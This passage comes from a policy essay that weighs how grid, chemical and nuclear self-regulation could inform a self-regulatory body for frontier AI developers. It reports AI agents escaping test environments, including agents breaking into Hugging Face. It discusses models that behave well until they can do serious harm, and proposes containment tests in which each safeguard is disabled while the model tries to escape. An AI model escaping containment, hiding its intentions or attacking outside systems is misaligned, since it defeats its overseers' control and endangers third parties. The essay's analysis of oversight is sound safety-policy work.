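FERC's argument is strongest for documents that operators use. A written joint procedure would have helped the two grid coordinators on duty during the 2003 blackout, whereas a signed form confirming that an employee has read the procedure mostly helps the auditor. An AI SRO could likewise ask for the alerts and test results that engineers already rely on, and require special paperwork only where those are insufficient.

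NERC and FERC fitted audits to risk, treated minor breaches more lightly, and cut some of the requirements. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to identify requirements that did little for reliability, and the next year it approved removing 34. NERC also tried to write self-correction into its cybersecurity standards, which told companies in 17 places to "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies. In November 2013 FERC ordered NERC to remove or clarify the phrase because it wasn't clear whether a company that found and fixed a lapse had broken the rule or followed it.

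Fear of violations can also slow new rules. First and Faugust report that NERC found this fear sometimes stalled the drafting of standards, so NERC planned a grace period after some new standards take effect. This is a reasonable concession if companies use the time to find their mistakes, and AI developers would probably need a similar period for tests they have never run.

### Whether companies find and fix more themselves

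Some of the clearest survey evidence comes from the early years and is discouraging. The first binding cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its facilities were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to the computer systems those facilities depended on. In April 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 31 percent of companies in a survey had identified even one critical asset, including 29 percent of power plant owners and operators. He asked companies to look again. Many small companies may have had no critical assets, but every company had an incentive to identify none, because it would then avoid most of the requirements.

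NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria. AI developers' safety frameworks still give them similar discretion to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. An SRO should at least have an outsider check the models that a developer classifies as safe.

More recent evidence is indirect. The rise in self-reports is ambiguous, but the misoperation data are better evidence about behavior. According to NERC's 2025 report, incorrect settings were still one of the two most common causes of misoperations, and the mix of causes barely changed between 2023 and 2024. A utility can find many wrong settings by checking its equipment before a fault occurs. In the Northeast, some equipment misoperated again before its owner had finished correcting the first problem.

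NERC could measure self-correction more directly with information it already collects. FERC requires a penalty filing to state how many days a violation lasted. NERC could track how long companies take to discover a violation and how long they then take to fix it, and publish both times for violations of similar seriousness. Falling times would be much better evidence of a healthy compliance culture than a rising number of self-reports. An AI SRO could record the same two times whenever a model escaped from a test.

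A good record can also create risk. Stanton asked David Hilt, a former NERC vice president who had helped investigate the 2003 blackout, what the greatest threat to reliability was. Hilt answered "Complacency", because companies and regulators might assume that mandatory standards had solved the problem.

### A chemical program without sanctions

Research on other industries can partly make up for the weak evidence on the grid, because some of it compares companies inside and outside a program. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. The association did not require outside audits at first, and it had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

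Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic emissions from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, weighted the chemicals by how harmful they were, and compared companies with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

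The companies that joined may have faced harder problems, so this doesn't prove that joining made them worse. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for such differences. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. But they also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

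The difference between pollution and accidents may come from who is harmed. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and can kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people nearby. If that is the reason, a voluntary AI program might help most where a failure directly hurts the developer, such as the theft of its model weights. It would probably do less to stop a developer from releasing a profitable model that could help someone attack a third party.

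The chemical studies show that signing a code is poor evidence of improvement, and that a voluntary program can attract companies that want its good name without changing much. They don't show that the White House accord will fail, because although the accord has no announced penalty, like early Responsible Care, it does call for outside auditors.

### Self-policing under inspection

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, much as NERC does.

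Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had a bad compliance history or had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies under threat may have promised only to avoid trouble. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

In a related 2011 study, they found that facilities that voluntarily reported violations did later improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected those facilities less, and the results suggest this trust was mostly justified. This supports NERC's practice of giving companies credit for self-reports. The earlier finding about companies with bad records supports FERC's insistence that Regional Entities review a company's controls before letting it log its own minor breaches.

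For AI, frequent inspection is the easiest of these conditions to copy. An SRO with six large developers could visit each of them every month. Avoiding explicit threats would be harder, because the labs began planning SAFA while the White House was considering a regulator of its own. Inspectors also can't measure how dangerous a model is as reliably as they can measure what comes out of a smokestack, so a developer's promise to police itself could stay symbolic for longer before anyone noticed.

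### Peer pressure on chief executives

The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the SRO that American nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes it, based on interviews and INPO's internal documents. The title refers to the fear that an accident at any reactor could close the whole industry.

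INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to watch how operators, mechanics and managers work, and it gives each plant a rating. INPO kept the ratings from the public but revealed them to the chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run utility knew that the other chief executives had seen its rating. Engineers' complaints about a plant could easily fail to reach the chief executive, who controlled the budget, but the ratings went to that person directly.

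Plants became more dependable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement, but his case study has no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversaw the same reactors, also tightened its rules after the accident.

Peer pressure by itself was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran it, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to change its senior leadership, and the chief executive left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once a regulator had closed the plant.

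An AI SRO could easily copy the meetings. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to meet regularly, and the SRO could use one meeting a year to show every chief executive how each company scored on containment and security. Under the accord, an auditor's findings go only to the audited company's board, so rivals would not learn of a bad result. The SRO would have to keep technical secrets out of the ratings, and it should give the full reports to its supervisor.

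Peer pressure would probably help most with a chief executive who didn't know how bad the company's controls were. It would help less with one who knew and had decided that speed mattered more, as OpenAI's executives appear to have done before the Hugging Face break-in. In that case the SRO would need a public agency able to stop the work, as INPO had at Peach Bottom.

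## Differences between the grid and AI development that affect enforcement

Nuclear operators took peer reviews seriously in large part because they feared that an accident at one reactor could close them all. Utilities on the same interconnection have an even more direct reason to care about each other's conduct. If one utility lets a tree grow into a power line, the resulting failure can cut off another's customers. AI developers have no such physical link. If one lab's agents escape from a test, its rivals' models keep running, and the rivals may gain some of its customers.

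### Whether rivals will police each other

Utilities with exclusive territories and regulated rates also had little competitive reason to cut corners. Many power plants now compete and can't be sure of recovering the cost of complying with a new rule, but NERC's standards still bind them, so competition doesn't make enforcement impossible.

Competition is much more intense in AI than in the grid industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is outpacing understanding of the technology. Thomas explains that a developer that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. He reports that OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting the time it spent testing models before release. An audit costs little compared with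 the billions of dollars spent on a frontier model, so delay is usually the more expensive part of compliance.

Suppose two equally capable developers are about to release new models, and a rule requires two weeks of testing first. If both release on the same day, each earns $20 million a day in profit. If only one skips testing, it has the only new model for two weeks and takes $10 million a day from its rival, or $140 million in total. If the rival skips, skipping is still more profitable, because a developer that tests alone loses $140 million. If both skip, neither gains anything and neither model has been tested.

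A binding rule lets both developers test without falling behind, but each can still gain by cheating. If cheating had a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $280 million to deter it. A utility also saves money by postponing tree trimming, but doing so doesn't win it customers from neighboring utilities. Racing therefore makes developers less likely to report their own breaches and increases the penalty an SRO needs to deter them.

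The main counter-argument is that the developer that ran the test in this example loses $140 million if its rival cheats, so it wants the SRO to catch the rival. Thomas therefore expects almost any rule to have some developer in favor of enforcing it. Rivals have also welcomed outside checks in principle. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

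However, praising a proposal is much easier than submitting to an inspection. A rival that wants a breach punished also may not know about it. Developers can test each other's released models, but they can't see a skipped test or an escape from an internal system. An SRO could make better use of rivalry by letting a member request an inspection of a competitor if it gives specific grounds. The SRO's staff should decide whether to inspect, since a developer could also use complaints to slow a rival down. To learn of internal breaches, the SRO would still depend on employees who come forward and on auditors with a right to see the records.

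Developers also have some reason to fear each other's accidents, because a serious one could lead the government to restrict every developer. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which added to the pressure for common standards. But the government can also restrict a single company. When it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June, other developers could keep selling theirs. Developers' common interest in preventing accidents is probably strongest for disasters large enough to turn the public against the whole industry, and weaker for the smaller breaches that an SRO would handle every week.

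Lawmakers could create a shared fate artificially. Thomas describes a proposal for the government to certify private governing bodies and protect their members from some lawsuits. If one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose the protection. He objects that bodies with few members would generate little peer pressure. Collective punishment could also give members that learned of a breach a reason to help hide it. The law could reduce this risk by letting any member that reported the breach keep its protection.

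Developers can share the financial cost of compliance more easily than the delay. If Thomas's levy on computing power paid for auditors and mandatory tests as well as the SRO's own budget, a developer would save nothing by choosing a cheap audit. But a levy could not easily compensate a developer for weeks lost to a competitor, so the testing period has to apply to all developers.

### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

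Unlike a utility, which can't move its power lines to a country with weaker rules, a developer can train a model abroad and sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. This weakens the SRO's power to bind companies. It also weakens its sanctions, because an SRO could order a company to stop offering a closed model but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

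Publishing the weights also lets users remove the developer's safeguards, and some open models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was tested by the safety nonprofit SaferAI and refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology that could be used for harm.

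How much open-weight models undermine rules for closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight models' scores on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

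The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

| Estimate | Ability compared | Best open-weight model | Lag |
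|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026, American models only | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The two cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. All these figures compare models that people outside the companies could use or test, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

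A lag of this size limits what an SRO could achieve by controlling closed models alone. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June. By 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. The index measures general ability, so Kimi was not necessarily better at whatever worried officials. But if open models gain a dangerous ability about as quickly, restricting it in closed models delays public access by months rather than years. The delay can still help if defenders use it, for example to repair software before attackers have a comparable model.

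Reviewing models before release could also shorten American developers' lead over Chinese ones. Hassabis proposes that developers share models with his standards body up to 30 days before release. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model to reach its level. If a review had delayed that closed model by the full 30 days, the gap would have been 34 days. The reduction would be smaller if the developer used the review period for other preparations, but American companies will argue that rules binding only them help Chinese competitors.

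Thomas would therefore regulate the companies that bring foreign models to American users. Cloud providers, resellers and businesses could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the version they use in the United States.

The supervising agency, rather than the SRO, would oversee open-weight models. It could test them at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy only registered models. They would also have to attest, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards or made it more dangerous by training it further.

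This plan gives the supervisor someone it can punish, because a bank or a cloud company has offices, contracts and records that an auditor can check. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That argument is probably right about everyday harms, but it is less convincing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because a criminal group would not consult the registry. The registry can therefore make the ordinary market safer without stopping deliberate misuse of weights that are already public.

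Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) cites NERC as one precedent and proposes an SRO that would check developers' safety and security practices before they launch frontier models on the American market. Other governments would agree to accept the SRO's verification automatically. Thomas also considers reciprocity the lasting solution, with each country testing its own companies' models and recognizing the others' approvals. Google's proposal sets no specific rule for open-weight models.

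The grid offers some precedent for international cooperation, since Canadian governments apply NERC's standards under their own authority. But Canada and the United States have a strong reason to cooperate because they share power lines and blackouts. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that even allies would hesitate to let an American body funded by industry judge international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed such a body at all. Reciprocity could begin among allies, but without China it would not cover the leading open-weight models.

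Hassabis says his framework could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. He would define "frontier" by threshold scores on a set of tests, exempt models below the thresholds, and update them regularly. If the thresholds rose with the best models, an open-weight model could avoid review even though its abilities would have required review a few months earlier. For dangerous abilities, the SRO should raise the thresholds only when it has evidence that models below the new ones are safe to release.

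The SRO could more easily enforce standards against American developers of open-weight models, because it could require tests before they publish their models, but the Constitution may limit such a rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. A testing requirement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had published criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court.

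Open models from foreign labs weaken rules on internal tests and the theft of weights less than they weaken rules on which abilities a released model may have. A developer that keeps its agents inside a test environment prevents them from breaking into other companies' computers, whatever foreign labs publish.

### How well anyone understands the failures

By 2007, when NERC's standards became binding, engineers had been studying large cascading blackouts for four decades. Utilities could dispute the cost of trimming trees, but they couldn't deny that a branch can short-circuit a line. Although the standards still missed some dangers, such as many small solar plants shutting down together, they were based on a type of failure that engineers could explain and simulate.

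AI developers have no comparable account of how their models might cause a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that abilities can spread quickly. It described self-regulation as a useful first step but argued that governments would have to help set and enforce standards. The escapes of 2026 gave developers real failures to study but no general way to predict what a new model will do.

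Experts also dispute the remedies. Kaplan, for example, worries that Pachocki's perplexity limits would encourage a riskier kind of training. If a safeguard might increase the danger, an auditor can confirm that every developer follows it without learning whether anyone is safer. A rule therefore has to be connected to the harm as well as checkable by outsiders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, a certificate issued on one date is also unreliable for a system that changes afterwards.

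The uncertainty is smaller for security and containment. Existing knowledge is enough to identify what OpenAI did wrong before the Hugging Face break-in. An AI SRO could adapt the grid's N-1 criterion by requiring a test environment to contain a model after any one safeguard fails. An evaluator would disable each safeguard in turn and have the model try to escape.

Two barriers that each fail 1 percent of the time would fail together once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent. But a model that finds a flaw in one barrier may be able to find a similar flaw in the other, so the barriers should rely on different software and staff. Redundancy also doesn't work well for a model's goals, because engineers can't switch off one "goal" and check that the others still make the model behave.

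Grid companies could learn from blackouts because power usually came back within hours or days, and investigators could trace the causes before the next large failure. AI developers might not have the same chance to recover and learn from an accident. A pathogen could keep spreading after the developer shut down the model that helped someone make it, and people might be unable to regain control of an AI system that escaped.

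Irreversible harm also weakens penalties. Thomas argues that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they couldn't pay for it. If an accident would do $5 trillion in damage and the developer is worth $500 billion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Insurance would cover little of the rest. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, with another layer of coverage from the government above that. This is another reason for an SRO to act before a dangerous test or release.

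AI developers can learn from near misses some of what grid operators learned from blackouts. After each serious escape, the supervisor could send in independent investigators, preserve the logs and publish the causes, as the task force did after the 2003 blackout. Other developers could then correct the same weakness. But this works only for failures that give a visible warning. A model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm might leave no smaller incident to investigate.

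### A supervisor without a published rulebook

When Congress gave FERC authority over reliability in 2005, FERC and its predecessor had been regulating interstate wholesale electricity sales since 1935. FERC already had a set of published procedures, a body of earlier decisions and experience defending those decisions in court. CAISI has no comparable history of regulating the companies whose models it tests.

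CAISI has relied on agreements to get access to models before their release. The Financial Times article *Google, xAI and Microsoft agree to US national security reviews* describes deals under which CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Council on Foreign Relations paper found in July that companies still granted access at their own discretion, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements.

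President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to create the voluntary review system. The order gave officials 60 days to design the system and up to 30 days to review each model before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the order also directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The order stated that the system would not be a licensing requirement.

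Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models returned on 1 July.

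On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations that officials had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration had now influenced the release of leading models from two companies within a month of announcing a voluntary system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

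Forcing a company to withdraw a leading model is a far heavier sanction than most of NERC's fines, but the legal basis for it is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a strained fit for access to a hosted model. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

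The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the letter to Anthropic "standardless". He contrasts it with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, but also wants protection against political favoritism.

The review framework didn't provide a public standard either, because the White House didn't publish it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft discussed a draft in Washington on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access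 to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

The grid once had published rules that no one could enforce, whereas federal officials in 2026 could stop an AI model without a public rule. Without one, Congress, courts and rival companies can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike, which makes the officials harder to hold accountable. The lack of a public rule would also weaken a self-regulatory organization (SRO), because a developer has less reason to spend months meeting the SRO's standards if an official can still stop its model under criteria the developer has never seen.

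Some secrecy is justified. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and that its findings could be national security secrets. On the grid, the details of a utility's weaknesses are confidential, but the security standards are public. An AI supervisor could similarly keep its test questions and results confidential while publishing which models need a review, how long the review may take, who decides and how a developer can appeal.

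The heads of the leading labs don't agree on how much the government should do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from the day the agency opens. Hassabis has proposed a body that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies. Under any of these plans, American officials would need staff who can judge the evidence about a model.
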